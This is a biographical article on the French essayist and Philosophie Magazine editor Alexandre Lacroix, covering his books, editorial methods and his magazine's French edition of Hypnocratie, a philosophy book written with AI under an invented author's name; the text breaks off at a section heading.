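# Alexandre Lacroix: French novelist, essayist and editor of Philosophie Magazine

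## Education, first books and Philosophie Magazine

Alexandre Lacroix is a French novelist and essayist who has edited *Philosophie Magazine*, a monthly that presents philosophy to general readers, since its launch in 2006. His views on artificial intelligence (AI) reach French readers largely through this post, which gives him a say in everything the magazine prints. In 2025 the magazine bought the French rights to *Hypnocratie*, a book of philosophy made with AI, and Lacroix presented it to readers in an interview, *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts* (2025).

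### Studies and books before 2006

Lacroix was born in Poitiers on 2 September 1975. Herder's *Alexandre Lacroix*, an author note from one of his Spanish-language publishers, lists a degree in economics, a master's in philosophy from the Sorbonne and a diploma from Sciences Po Paris, a politics and social science university where many French officials and journalists train. Arpa Editores' *Alexandre Lacroix* carries the same text in Spanish, so the two notes count as one source, and neither dates the degrees. The master's is the highest qualification they mention, so when publishers call him a philosopher, they mean that he writes about philosophy for the public rather than that he is a university researcher.

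In a later book on scepticism, Lacroix describes how he became interested in philosophy. According to *Redevenons sceptiques*, a review in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, he credits two works with waking him from his "dogmatic slumber". One is Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality*, which looks for the historical and psychological origins of moral values instead of taking them as given. The other is the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, the main surviving handbook of ancient scepticism, which teaches readers to oppose every argument with another of equal weight and then suspend judgement. The reviewer compares the tone to a coming-of-age novel, which is a reason to read the story as a literary self-portrait rather than a record of his studies.

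The first firm date in Lacroix's career is 3 June 1998, when the BnF, France's national library, opened its file on him. He was 22. The earliest book cited in the file is a novel, *Premières volontés* ("First Wishes", a reversal of the French phrase for a last will). Another novel, *Un point dans le ciel* ("A Dot in the Sky"), followed in 2004. In 2005 he published *La grâce du criminel*, which Open Library lists as a 191-page essay. In French publishing, an *essai* is a book of argued non-fiction for general readers, often in the first person, and *grâce* can mean either grace or a pardon. He was therefore writing both fiction and argued non-fiction before he edited *Philosophie Magazine*. The two catalogues give the books' genres and dates but no publishers or summaries, so his arguments can't be determined from them.

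### The launch of the magazine

*Philosophie Magazine* published its first issue in April 2006, when Lacroix was thirty. He was in charge from its creation, according to *Alexandre Lacroix*, a note by Speakers Academy, a bureau that hires him out as a lecturer. How a young novelist got the job is undocumented, and the notices that describe the launch do not name the founder. The only other known participant is the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven, who had worked at the literary magazine *Lire* from 2002 to 2005. He helped launch the new magazine and has written a column for it since the first issue, according to Speakers Academy's *Raphaël Enthoven*. The publisher Gallimard has collected those columns in three volumes.

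Philo Éditions, an independent company, publishes the magazine. According to Bfm Limoges' *La revue du mois* (2026), the magazine's stated purpose is to make philosophy accessible to curious, cultivated readers with no training in it, and to look at the contemporary world philosophically, from politics and society to science and the arts. Each issue combines long articles, interviews and a dossier, the themed group of articles at its centre. The magazine professes no allegiance to any political movement or school of thought. The Limoges notice is a municipal library's recommendation to its borrowers, and much of it reads like the magazine's own publicity, so it is better evidence of the editors' aims than of their success.

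Two early dossiers had themes from outside the philosophy syllabus. The one in September 2007 was about how a person becomes a hero and how a person becomes a torturer, an old moral question phrased as a newspaper reader might put it. The one in June 2008 was "Made in China", on trade and geopolitics. *Elisabeth de Fontenay*, a page of library notes from the Cégep de Trois-Rivières, a college in Quebec, lists both issues at 98 pages and 10.50 Canadian dollars each.

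Philosophie Magazine published its twelfth issue in September 2007, seventeen months after its first, which was well short of a monthly pace. It later settled at about ten issues a year, with number 163 in October 2022 and number 173 in October 2023.

Speakers Academy, a speakers' bureau, lists two awards for Philosophie Magazine: best new magazine of the year in 2006 and magazine of the year in 2010. Herder says the association of French magazine publishers gave the 2010 award. The 2006 award is sourced only to Speakers Academy, which does not name the body that gave it.

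### Editor-in-chief or editorial director

French magazines often have both a *rédacteur en chef* (editor-in-chief), who typically runs the production of each issue, and a more senior *directeur de la rédaction* (editorial director), who is responsible for the editorial content as a whole. Writers have used both titles for Lacroix.

The dated evidence favours the higher title, *directeur de la rédaction*. Ville de Paris' *Les Mots* (2017), a press invitation from the city government, gives him that title, and the BnF used it when it revised its file in October 2024, specifying "en 2024". Atlantico's *Alexandre Lacroix*, an undated note on a French news site, calls him *rédacteur en chef* and lists a 2011 book among his works. Speakers Academy's "editor-in-chief" could translate either title. Lacroix may have begun as editor-in-chief and been promoted between about 2011 and 2017, or Atlantico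 may have used the more familiar term. No dated document establishes which explanation is correct.

It is also unclear whether he still holds the post in December 2026. The latest dated source for his title is the BnF's entry of October 2024. His interview on *Hypnocratie* shows that he was still writing for the magazine in May 2025, but it doesn't establish that he still held the post.

### How he edits

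Lacroix writes a good deal of the magazine himself. *Alexandre Lacroix*, his author page on Cairn.info, a French platform for journals and magazines, lists 631 articles. That would average about three for each of the 189 issues up to May 2025, or slightly fewer without his pieces for other titles. His listed co-authors include frequent contributors such as Cédric Enjalbert, Martin Legros and Victorine de Oliveira. They also include the anthropologist Philippe Descola and the philosophers Catherine Malabou, Clément Rosset and Byung-Chul Han. Most of these four are probably listed because the platform credits an interview to both parties, and if so, interviews make up much of his output.

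Lacroix often brings two people together to discuss a question. For *Sous le règne des philosophes ?* (2022) ("Under the Rule of Philosophers?"), he invited two philosophers who had taken over large French institutions within a month of each other in the autumn of 2022. Adèle Van Reeth had become director of the public radio station France Inter, and Frédéric Worms had become director of the École normale supérieure, the elite college in Paris that has trained many of France's best-known philosophers. As they were starting their new jobs, Lacroix asked them how one governs with philosophy and what tools it offers for working life. The title alludes to Plato's proposal that philosophers should be kings, but the questions are closer to those of a new manager, which suits a magazine whose readers mostly work outside philosophy.

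A year later, Lacroix's *L'Art de mettre la mort en échec* (2023) brought together the novelist Jean-Philippe Toussaint and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, one of the world's leading chess players, to discuss why a simple game makes so strong a metaphor for existence. Toussaint, who had played chess since his youth, had just published *L'Échiquier* ("The Chessboard"), and online tutorials and apps had made the game more popular than ever. The article's title, "the art of holding death in check", plays on *échecs* (chess) and *mettre en échec* (to thwart). No professional philosopher took part, but the question was philosophical, and Toussaint's understanding of chess as an image complemented Vachier-Lagrave's experience of it as a job. Like the previous year's conversation, this one ran on pages 28 to 33 of its issue, which suggests that the magazine had a regular slot for such encounters.

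He also interviews individual thinkers at length. *Baptiste Morizot* (2023) is a six-page interview with a philosopher who studies how humans live alongside other species, on the publication of his book *L'Inexploré* ("The Unexplored"). Morizot treats the ecological crisis as a shock to old beliefs, and therefore as a good moment to invent new ones, rather than frightening readers with its scale.

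When Lacroix writes without a partner, the method is closer to a teacher's. *A quoi ressemblerait la belle mort ?* (2024) ("What Would a Good Death Look Like?") starts from the quarrel over reform of the French law on euthanasia. The article leaves the legal question to one side and sets out three ways in which philosophers have tried to reconcile people with being mortal:

- A person can learn to give up the body. This is the path of Plato's Socrates, who goes calmly to his execution because he takes philosophy to be practice in separating the soul from the body.
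- A person can conclude that death is nothing. The classic argument is that of Epicurus: while we exist death is absent, and once it arrives we no longer exist, so it touches neither the living nor the dead.
- A person can keep death in mind because the thought of it keeps us awake. Here the fear is not argued away at all, but put to use.

The three conflict because the first usually relies on a soul that outlives the body, the second works only if nothing outlives it, and the third gives up the peace of mind that the other two promise. The four-page survey leaves the reader to choose among them. Its subject index runs from ancient philosophy to the twentieth-century French philosophers Emmanuel Levinas and Marcel Conche.

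Judging only from their catalogue summaries, each of these pieces was prompted by the news: two appointments, two new books and a bill. Most also centre on a plain question that a reader without training could have asked.

### Other editing and teaching

Lacroix is involved in at least two offshoots of the magazine. He advises its German edition, according to Speakers Academy, and has written for *Philonomist*, an online publication that applies philosophy to business and work. *Philonomist* grew out of the magazine in 2017 and, according to Cairn.info, was founded in its offices. Lacroix's contributions include a 2023 article on self-improvement, and *Philonomist* is the one outlet where his training in economics is obviously useful.

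Lacroix directs Les grands mots ("The Big Words"), a series of short philosophical books at the Paris publisher Autrement. CiNii's *Collection les grands mots*, from the shared catalogue of Japan's academic libraries, lists nine titles. The series may well have more, since the catalogue includes only books those libraries hold.

| Year | Author | Title | Subtitle in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Barbara Cassin | *La nostalgie* | When is one ever at home? Ulysses, Aeneas, Arendt |
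| 2013 | Pierre Zaoui | *La discrétion* | The art of disappearing |
| 2014 | Henri Atlan | *Croyances* | How can the world be explained? |
| 2015 | Dominique Lecourt | *L'égoïsme* | Must we really think of others? |
| 2015 | Alain Badiou | *Le noir* | Flashes of a non-colour |
| 2016 | Tristan Garcia | *La vie intense* | A modern obsession |
| 2017 | Michel Crépu | *L'admiration* | Against idolatry |
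| 2023 | Gérald Bronner | *Les origines* | Why do we become who we are? |
| 2024 | Claro | *L'échec* | How to fail better |

The series follows a formula similar to the magazine's. Each author takes an everyday word, and the subtitle often turns it into a question. Garcia, a novelist and philosopher, wrote about the intense life, the wish to feel more and more strongly, and treated it as a modern invention with a history. Lacroix also included authors from outside philosophy, such as the sociologist Bronner, the literary critic Crépu, and the novelist and translator Claro.

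He also teaches at Sciences Po, where he studied. His subjects, according to Herder, are creative writing and "political humanities", the study of politics through literature, philosophy and the arts.

Lacroix founded the writing school Les Mots ("Words") with Élise Nebout, who specialised in helping start-up companies grow. City officials inaugurated it on 26 January 2017 at 4 rue Dante, in the Latin Quarter of Paris. The city's invitation described it as a writing workshop and, in a term borrowed from the start-up world, an "accelerator" for writers. The school caters to amateurs as well as would-be novelists. Sortiraparis' *Valentine's Day* (2023), an events listing, advertised an online evening there on how to write a love letter, led by the author Maud Jan-Ailleret. It also called Les Mots the first writing school in France, a promotional claim for which it gave no evidence. The school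 was still active at the start of 2026, when Manon (2026), in *Nights of Reading 2026 in Paris*, announced a workshop and a public reading there on 22 January, part of a festival that the state's National Book Centre organises every winter.

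## Novels and essays since 2006

Lacroix kept writing books while working for the magazine, the series and the school. Arpa Editores credits him with more than twenty essays and novels for adults and eight books for children. The children's books include the *Dragons* picture books, illustrated by Ronan Badel, about a young dragon. In the first English volume (2018), according to Toppsta's summary, the dragon must make mischief in a village to prove himself to his father.

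In his essays for adults, Lacroix tends to start from an ordinary situation, often one of his own, and then turn to philosophers for help with it. Little is on record about three of his books for adults, *Voyage au centre de Paris* (2013), *Devant la beauté de la nature* (2018) and *La Naissance d'un père* (2020), beyond their titles and dates.

### Television and the kiss

*Le Téléviathan* is part of Café Voltaire, Flammarion's series of short polemical essays. The title combines *télé* (television) with Leviathan, the sea monster whose name Thomas Hobbes gave to the all-powerful state. The book is therefore presumably about the power of television, but Atlantico mentions it without summarising it.

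Lacroix (2011) explains in *Contribution à la théorie du baiser* ("Contribution to the Theory of the Kiss") that the essay began one December evening, when his wife complained that he did not kiss her enough. He shrugged, but later that night he typed out some thoughts on why such a simple gesture seemed useless or difficult to him, and these became the first chapter.

The title is a joke borrowed from Søren Kierkegaard. The narrator of his *Diary of a Seducer* plans a treatise with the same name, remarks that nobody has written one, and wonders whether philosophers neglect the subject or don't understand it. Lacroix writes as a husband who has to ask himself what a kiss is for, unlike Kierkegaard's narrator, who is a cold and practised manipulator.

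Lacroix moves between his own memories, from adolescence to married love, and a cultural history of kissing that runs from ancient Rome through the Renaissance poets to Freud and Hollywood. He also uses the myth in Plato's *Symposium* that humans were spherical until Zeus cut them in two, leaving each half looking for the other. According to the publisher's description of the German edition, *Kleiner Versuch über das Küssen*, all this interpretation leads back to the happiness of kissing someone you love. The mock-scholarly use of "theory" in the French title suggests that Lacroix knew this conclusion was modest.

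Cairn.info says the book was published in 2012, but the book trade's record gives 28 August 2011, and Atlantico and Open Library also give 2011. The later date is probably a mistake or the date of a reprint.

### Scepticism as a way of life

Flammarion published *Comment vivre lorsqu'on ne croit en rien ?* ("How to Live When You Believe in Nothing") in 2014. The book, reviewed in Le Quotidien du Médecin, is the source of Lacroix's story about waking from his "dogmatic slumber". The phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, who said that David Hume's doubts had woken him. Unlike Kant, who then built a system to answer scepticism, Lacroix became a sceptic.

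His two awakeners, Nietzsche and Sextus, attack belief in different ways. Nietzsche's unflattering history of moral values weakens a reader's confidence in them without proving them wrong, since a belief with a discreditable origin can still be true. Sextus's method of opposing equal arguments works on any belief and leads to suspended judgement, or *epochè* in Greek. Sextus says that calm then follows, though the sceptic had expected to find it by settling the question.

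Sextus traced this way of thinking to Pyrrho, who lived from about 365 to 275 BC and, like Socrates, taught only by word of mouth. Because Pyrrho left no writings, later readers have been able to interpret him fairly freely, as Lacroix does.

He first deals with three objections. One is that a person who doubts everything ought to begin by doubting doubt. If he is certain that everything is uncertain, he contradicts himself, and if he is not certain of it, nobody else has much reason to agree. Cunty (2018) recalls in *Le doute a ses raisons* that, largely because of this problem, a long tradition has refused to treat scepticism as a serious doctrine and has even wondered whether any real sceptics ever existed. Cunty was reviewing a study by Stéphane Marchand, who argues instead that a person can live in doubt without incoherence. Sextus answered the objection by letting the sceptic's formulas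 apply to themselves, and compared them to a purgative drug that leaves the body along with whatever it expels.

The next objection is that systematic doubt traps the sceptic in what the reviewer calls a closed alternative, in which nothing proves that the Big Bang happened and nothing proves that it didn't. This is arguably the most damaging of the three objections for a modern reader, because it challenges the idea that opposing arguments weigh the same. In cosmology they plainly do not, because physicists have measured radiation left over from the early universe, and a sceptic who calls the question balanced has to ignore that evidence.

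The last charge against the sceptic is that he evades and puts off every decision, like Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical fable that dies because it cannot choose between eating and drinking. The ancient Pyrrhonists' practical reply was to act on how things appeared to them, which for the donkey would mean drinking when it felt thirsty. They ate when they were hungry, followed local custom and practised a trade, without holding that any of it was right in itself.

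Lacroix replies that, for him, *epochè* means putting the world in brackets for a while and switching off everything that weighs on a person, which has little to do with indecision. He describes such moments as a levitation more serene than that of love. Descartes doubted the world methodically to find something he could be sure of, whereas Lacroix wants to step out of it so that he can come back reconciled with it.

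This is a reasonable answer to the first objection, since a state of mind is not a claim and so cannot contradict itself. It is a weaker answer to the third, because someone who has spent a few serene moments outside the world still has to return and choose, and the review doesn't indicate how Lacroix thinks they should do so. Feeling serene about the Big Bang also doesn't provide evidence about it.

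Lacroix's *epochè* also seems to owe something to Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, whom the reviewer does not mention. In the early twentieth century, Husserl used the terms "bracketing" and "switching off" for setting aside the question of whether the world exists in order to describe how it appears. If the wording is Lacroix's own, his interpretation of Pyrrho is rather modern. The calm he describes also comes in instants, whereas Sextus promised one that would last through ordinary days.

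The reviewer found the tone pleasant and the philosophy slightly precious, described the book as an invitation to travel with a romanticism that is "un brin dandy" (a touch dandyish), and ended by telling readers to go ahead and try it. The review is teasing rather than hostile, but it is the most critical on record for any of these books.

### The internet, transhumanism and conspiracy theories

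*Ce qui nous relie* (2016) is Lacroix's most direct treatment of technology before ChatGPT. Most of the available information about it comes from *What Binds Us*, the 2 Seas Agency's foreign rights page for the book. The book's premise is that digital technology has transformed friendship, work and trade within one generation, and has then changed how people think about knowledge, history, the body and death. Lacroix followed three men to investigate these changes.

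The first is Peter Thiel, the American billionaire who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook. Thiel appears as a backer of researchers, programmers and doctors in Silicon Valley who want to connect the human body to machines and push back the boundary between life and death. Their project is transhumanism, the use of technology to alter human beings. Lacroix asks whether it is a technophile's utopia or a kind of salvation.

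The subject changes to the state with Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who had published confidential government documents on a large scale and was then living in a refuge in England. Lacroix argues that after WikiLeaks and the whistleblowers, nobody can think about surveillance, state power or the freedom of citizens as they did before. He asks what form political action will now take.

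The third man, Philippe, is far less famous. He lives in Paraguay and calls himself a "truther", someone who believes official accounts hide the truth. He claims to reveal secret weapons and secret societies. Lacroix uses his time with Philippe to ask how anyone can separate fact from fantasy in the history of their own time.

It is unclear whether Lacroix met all three, although the word "followed" suggests he did. He evidently travelled for the essay, since a critic at the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* wrote that it mixes philosophy with field investigation, and the agency describes it as a world tour. Neither says that he interviewed Thiel or Assange. Philippe is the only one of the three without a public profile, so Lacroix could hardly have written about him without talking to him.

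Lacroix concludes in the book that the web is a revolution whose effects are beginning to reach the foundations of our humanity. The billionaire, the fugitive and the conspiracy theorist illustrate this claim well, because each has taken a tendency of the internet about as far as it will go, but they are weaker evidence of what has happened to everybody else. Conspiracy theories and the wish to escape death are also much older than the web, so Lacroix has to show that the web changed their reach or force. The agency's summary does not explain how he does this.

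According to the rights agency, the book sold more than 7,000 copies. A critic at *Les Inrockuptibles* found it "disturbing but fascinating" and praised Lacroix for using humour to make transhumanism and conspiracy theories accessible. *Livres Hebdo*, the French book trade's weekly, called it an exciting investigation. Another notice compared it to *Philosophie Magazine*, since in both Lacroix sets everyday reality against the major theories. The agency has no reason to quote bad reviews, so these extracts do not show how critics as a whole received the book.

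Artificial intelligence does not appear in the agency's summary. The closest subject is the link between bodies and machines, which concerns extending human life rather than building a machine that can reason or write. Lacroix may mention AI in the book, but it was not one of the three questions he organised it around.

### Freedom inside the system

Lacroix returned to technology in *Comment ne pas être esclave du système ?* ("How Not to Be a Slave to the System"), published by Allary in Paris in 2021. This time he wrote about people who have to live with technology rather than billionaires who can invest in it.

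In the preface to the Spanish edition, *Cómo no ser un esclavo del sistema*, Lacroix describes a scene he has witnessed several times. An intellectual gives a long, well-argued lecture against the globalised economy, and the audience agrees with all of it. Then a man who distributes spare parts in the car industry raises his hand. He says he is good at his job, which feeds his family and has to pay for his daughter's studies. If he left to make goat's cheese in the country, he might put his children at risk. And if everyone in France did the same, he asks, wouldn't the country end up as a vassal of China and India? The lecturer smiles and gives a vague, comforting reply that leaves him no wiser. Lacroix presents the book as an answer to the man.

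It begins with Descartes beside a stove in Germany, on a winter day he recalls in the *Discourse on Method* (1637). With no company and no worries, he was free to examine everything he had learned. Lacroix reads this radical disconnection as the founding experience of modernity. Descartes then applied the same disconnection to thought itself. His first rule was to accept only "clear and distinct" ideas, and in Lacroix's reading an idea becomes clear once the thinker has cut it off from the ideas around it.

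Lacroix thinks the rule is a poor test of truth, because it concerns how an idea looks to the person thinking it and doesn't show whether the idea is accurate. He compares it to believing only simple theories, or accepting only explanations with a single cause. If reality is complex and nothing ever has just one cause, a person who reasons like this will never understand anything. Such a person would be like a walker in thick fog who decides, on a whim, that pure light is bathing the landscape.

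The rule was still influential. Lacroix argues that Descartes laid the basis for a "regime of separation" that shaped Western culture for several centuries. He traces its influence first in literature, where Nicolas Boileau told poets in *Art poétique* (1674) that they would express clearly whatever they conceived well. Lacroix admits that he is sampling quickly from a very large history. A reader could fairly object that a line of verse about style is weak evidence for a claim about a whole civilisation.

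The publisher's description of the Dutch edition, *Manifest voor een vrij leven* ("Manifesto for a Free Life"), gives the clearest account of the practical conclusion. The edition's subtitle lists the forces at issue as technology, digitalisation and bureaucracy. The technological system brings progress, but also dehumanisation and the exploitation of other people. People cannot leave it, and submitting to it completely is no solution. Lacroix proposes a middle way, in which people stay inside the system and live by their own ideals, and he expects this to give them a meaningful life and eventually produce a better world.

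The last chapter's title calls for a "post-utilitarianism". Utilitarianism judges actions by how much well-being they produce, so the title suggests that Lacroix wants ideals to be valued for more than their results.

This is more useful to the man with the spare parts than the lecturer's smile, because he can keep his job and his daughter can keep studying. It also removes the worry about China and India, since nobody has to leave the economy. Creating a better world is harder. Private ideals will change the system only if they lead people to act differently at work, and then the man may again have to ask how much he can risk.

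### Sex and damaged landscapes

Lacroix published two essays with Allary in 2022. One of them, *Apprendre à faire l'amour* ("Learning to Make Love"), came out on 5 May. A Spanish translation appeared the same year, and a Flammarion paperback followed in July 2025.

In the introduction to *Aprender a hacer el amor*, the Spanish edition, Lacroix explains why the subject belongs to philosophy as well as to sexology. He disagrees with Freud, who opened his *Three Essays on the Theory of Sexuality* (1905) by comparing the sexual drive to hunger. A plate of spaghetti ends hunger for a few hours, but masturbation, which is available to almost anyone with a little privacy, relieves the physical tension and often leaves the frustration. Having a partner doesn't always remove it, because many people in affectionate couples with regular sex lives still feel that something is lacking. Lacroix therefore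 asks what about sexual desire makes its fulfilment impossible to guarantee.

Lacroix tries to describe good sex much as Socrates and other ancient philosophers tried to define the good life, a method he concedes is debatable. His 31 short chapters cover subjects such as clothes, laughter, habit, rhythm and sleep. He contrasts his description with the dominant Western script for sex, which he names "freudporno". By his figures, people have sex between five and ten thousand times in a lifetime, and he doubts that many of those occasions are memorable. He calls his description a utopia. Political utopias often end in disaster when people try to realise them, but he is willing to bet that an erotic one can do no harm.

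He anticipates two complaints. He writes as a heterosexual man, because he believes that nobody can write credibly about sex except from experience, and he leaves other readers to work out how far his ideas apply to them. He also says little about consent, the focus of much contemporary sexual ethics, and assumes adults who desire each other. Both choices are candid, but they have drawbacks. He still hopes to identify what is "universal" in sexual pleasure, and one man's observations are limited evidence for that. Couples who desire each other can also disagree about a particular act, a problem he seems to recognise, since he gives chapters to brutality, male domination and the difference between limits and preferences.

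Lacroix's second book of 2022, *Au cœur de la nature blessée* ("In the Heart of Wounded Nature"), appeared on 29 September, after a summer of fires, storms and heatwaves. He argues that the picture of nature as primeval forest and wild animals is obsolete, because pollution, warming and species loss have affected every ecosystem and no untouched nature is left outside a few reserves. He asks what pleasure and wonder people can still find in their surroundings, and whether anyone can bring back vanished landscapes.

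Lacroix looks for answers in places including the Baltic, Lake Titicaca, Taiwan and the hills of Burgundy. The publisher describes the result as a clear-sightedness that leads to commitment instead of sadness. This is more a hope than a finding, because a reader who learns to enjoy a damaged landscape might just as easily stop minding the damage.

Lacroix's most recent book on record is *Devenir écrivain* ("Becoming a Writer"), which Allary published on 21 August 2025. It follows a lonely student in Paris who is desperate to be published and carries on a written dialogue with his dead father. The student's life and writing shape each other. Allary presents the 366-page book as Lacroix's account of his own literary beginnings, but also calls it a *roman vrai* ("true novel"), which leaves unclear how much of it he invented.

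## Writing and publishing on artificial intelligence since 2023

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which has learned from an enormous collection of texts to predict the next word, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Its answers often read as if somebody had thought about them, so its release gave ordinary readers a reason to ask the old philosophical question of whether a machine can think.

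French-speaking philosophers took up the subject within months. Avenati, Chardel and colleagues published *ChatGPT, Socrate et moi* in the April 2023 issue of the review *Esprit*. In *ChatGPT en philosophie ou le retour du débat entre Descartes et Pascal*, Boissieu recalls that spring, when Elon Musk and hundreds of experts called for a six-month pause in AI development, students were handing in essays that ChatGPT had written, and some universities banned it. Boissieu objects that such essays are not authentic thoughts.

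The debate in his title is nearly four centuries old. Descartes argued in the *Discourse on Method* that no machine could arrange words well enough to answer whatever people said to it. Pascal, who built a calculating machine, believed its results came closer to thought than anything animals do, but he denied that it had a will. ChatGPT does roughly what Descartes thought a machine never could. Pascal's objection is harder to dismiss, because fluent answers are not evidence that a machine has a will.

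### What Lacroix has signed

Lacroix's only known signed piece about AI since ChatGPT's release is his May 2025 interview with the Italian essayist Andrea Colamedici about *Hypnocratie*. AI was not a main subject of *Ce qui nous relie*, so the interview is also his earliest documented work on AI. His known articles from 2023 and 2024 are about chess, ecology, self-improvement and death.

*Philosophie Magazine* had covered AI before then, in a four-page article in April 2024 by a guest writer, Pascal Chabot, a philosopher who specialises in technology. *L'IA va-t-elle rendre le langage payant ?* ("Will AI Make Us Pay for Language?"; Chabot, 2024) is about the future of reading and writing in the age of ChatGPT. The question was practical because OpenAI was already selling subscriptions to a better version of the program. The magazine's German edition, which Lacroix advises, later ran an article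 on the *Hypnocratie* affair. Its title, *Der Xun-Test*, is a pun on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Nothing connects Lacroix with the writing of either article.

### An invented philosopher

Colamedici, who was born in Rome in 1987, founded the publishing house Tlon with Maura Gancitano. Tlön is an imaginary planet in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which a secret society writes the planet's encyclopaedia and real people gradually begin to live by it. Colamedici put his own invention in a series called Hrönir, Borges's word for objects that come into being because somebody is looking for them, which gave readers who knew the story a fair clue that it was invented.

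The book reached Italian shops as *Ipnocrazia* on 15 January 2025, according to the Argentine business newspaper El Cronista. *Hypnocracy* (2025), a page about the affair by the publisher Edizioni Tlon, gives January 2024 instead. This is almost certainly a mistake, because reviewers treated the book as new in early 2025 and Xun's own website dates his appearance to late 2024.

The cover named Jianwei Xun as the author, and the book credited Colamedici only as the translator from English. In his translator's note, Colamedici wrote that he had felt at once that he was facing "something rare". He also described Xun as a philosopher and media theorist, born in Hong Kong and living in Berlin. According to a profile on the paper-sharing site Academia.edu, Xun had studied in Dublin and spent years advising global institutions on "strategic narratives". The publisher recalls that some readers saw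 him as the heir of Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist of simulation, and others as the heir of Byung-Chul Han, one of the thinkers listed among Lacroix's co-authors.

The book uses "hypnocracy" to mean a form of power that acts directly on consciousness. Older regimes controlled bodies and repressed ideas, whereas a hypnocracy keeps people in a permanent light trance. A constant stream of digital content steers their attention, and platforms hold them in suspense by promising satisfactions that never quite arrive. Political leaders drain words of meaning and spread several incompatible versions of reality, until hardly anyone tries to tell true from false. The book calls Donald Trump and Elon Musk the "high priests" of this system. Since nobody can simply leave it, the book recommends "perceptual sovereignty", or keeping a core of independent judgement while living among these stories.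 In 2021, Lacroix had similarly advised readers to live by their own ideals inside a technological system they could not leave.

### How Colamedici worked with the machines

Colamedici described his method to La Nación (2025), another Argentine newspaper, a week after the truth came out. He used mainly ChatGPT and Claude, a similar program from Anthropic. Working alone, he first developed ideas from his earlier books. He then gave the results to both programs and, in long conversations, asked them above all to dispute what he had written. He also set their answers against each other, so that the argument had three sides. He called this a "contrastive" use of AI and compared it to the Socratic method of drawing out ideas through questions.

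Colamedici wanted objections that he would have to answer, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a book about manipulation hands over the thinking. He found it hard to keep the style consistent and to produce anything original, and he thought originality required a human contribution. Some ideas surprised him because he could no longer tell whether they were his or a program's.

It is still unclear how much of the finished text the programs wrote. The Spanish news agency EFE called Xun a product of artificial intelligence in *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025), published in El Austral de Osorno. Colamedici rejects that description and says Xun came out of a relationship between human and artificial intelligences. His account is plausible because the book grew out of his own earlier work, but he is the only witness to the conversations.

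In April 2025, he also told La Nación that a philosopher generated entirely by AI could only rework patterns found in human texts and would lack human philosophy's grounding in lived experience. The models available in late 2026 are far stronger than the ones he used, so his claim about reworking patterns now holds up less well than his claim about experience.

### From success to disclosure

The first printing was 70 numbered copies. Three reprints followed within a month, according to *El Cronista*. *Le Figaro* published an interview with Xun, so somebody must have answered the newspaper's questions on his behalf.

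Reviewers discussed Xun as a living colleague before it became public that he was not a real person. *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia* (Cimatti, 2025), published in the Italian online magazine Doppiozero on 28 February, welcomed him as someone who, at last, was neither complaining nor terrified of artificial intelligence. *Le Grand Continent*, a French review of politics and ideas, gave his essay on hypnocracy twenty pages in its printed annual volume.

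Gianluca Misuraca, a consultant on technology diplomacy, introduced the concept of hypnocracy at a round table on AI and democracy in Cannes on 14 February. The Spanish newspaper *El País* covered it in an article on 26 March.

Sabina Minardi, a senior editor at the Italian weekly *L'Espresso*, found him out. EFE reports that she had doubts about the writing and asked to interview the author. Her requests led her to the supposed translator, who admitted what he had done. *L'Espresso* published her story on 4 April 2025. On the same day *Le Grand Continent* ran an interview in which "Xun" called himself a device born of a dialogue between Colamedici and AI programs. Le Grand Continent's *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025) later described this as the review's own revelation. The review could hardly have prepared the interview without some warning, so Colamedici had evidently begun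 to manage the disclosure by the time it came.

### When the magazine bought the rights

Philosophie Magazine Éditeur, the magazine's book imprint, published the French edition, *Hypnocratie*. The date of the contract is not public, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Two things suggest that the magazine bought the rights before 4 April. Edizioni Tlon's chronology places the start of the French, Spanish and English translations before the disclosure. It gets the year wrong, but Tlon is less likely to have confused the order of events. Colamedici also told La Nación on 11 April that the French imprint had already translated the book, and a week is very little time to buy and translate one. Rosamerón, the publisher of the Spanish edition, was taking advance orders by 7 April, so it had almost certainly bought its rights while Xun was still believed to be a real person.

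The magazine's introduction to Lacroix's interview, however, taken literally, suggests that the editors knew how Colamedici had made the book when they bought the French rights. It says they bought them because the book's "genèse" and "réception" had so astonished them, and the genesis was the collaboration with AI, which the public learned about only on 4 April. The editors may have bought the rights very soon after the disclosure, or Colamedici may have told them in confidence earlier. It is also possible that the writer of the introduction, which is unsigned and dates from after the disclosure, tidied up the order of events.

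A purchase before the disclosure seems more likely than not. It matters more whether the editors already knew the truth, because if they did, they would have been preparing to present an invented author to French readers. There is no evidence that they did this, and none about what Lacroix knew before 4 April. If he did not know, his magazine was among those Colamedici deceived.

### The interview of May 2025

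Lacroix's interview with Colamedici takes up five pages of issue 189. According to the introduction, *Hypnocratie* raises "avec brio" (brilliantly) the question of whether a philosophical text written with AI can have a worldwide influence. The introduction also describes Colamedici as inspired by Borges and the situationists, radical artists and theorists of the 1950s and 1960s who turned the images and slogans of consumer society against it.

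The headline, which translates as "AI is an extraordinarily powerful tool for constructing concepts", quotes Colamedici, and nothing on record shows that Lacroix shares this opinion. Lacroix conducted the interview, and his magazine was also selling the book, so he had a commercial reason to give Colamedici a good hearing. Lacroix, who has written a book in favour of suspending judgement, did not publish his own verdict.

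In *What Is Philosophy?* (1991), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari defined philosophy as making concepts, and Colamedici uses nearly the same definition. If that definition is right, a machine that helps people construct concepts helps with the central work of philosophy, as well as with chores such as summarising and translating.

His evidence is mainly the spread of the word "hypnocracy". Commentators used it to interpret fake news, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images and recordings) and the communication strategies of politicians such as Trump, Giorgia Meloni and Javier Milei, and it gained an entry in the French Wiktionary. The entry is weak evidence, because volunteers write the Wiktionary and a new word needs only some use to get in. More importantly, the word spread while readers believed that a well-travelled philosopher from Hong Kong had coined it, so nobody can separate the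 appeal of the concept from the appeal of its supposed author. The case answers the magazine's question about influence only for a text whose readers did not know that AI had helped to write it.

### Deception or experiment

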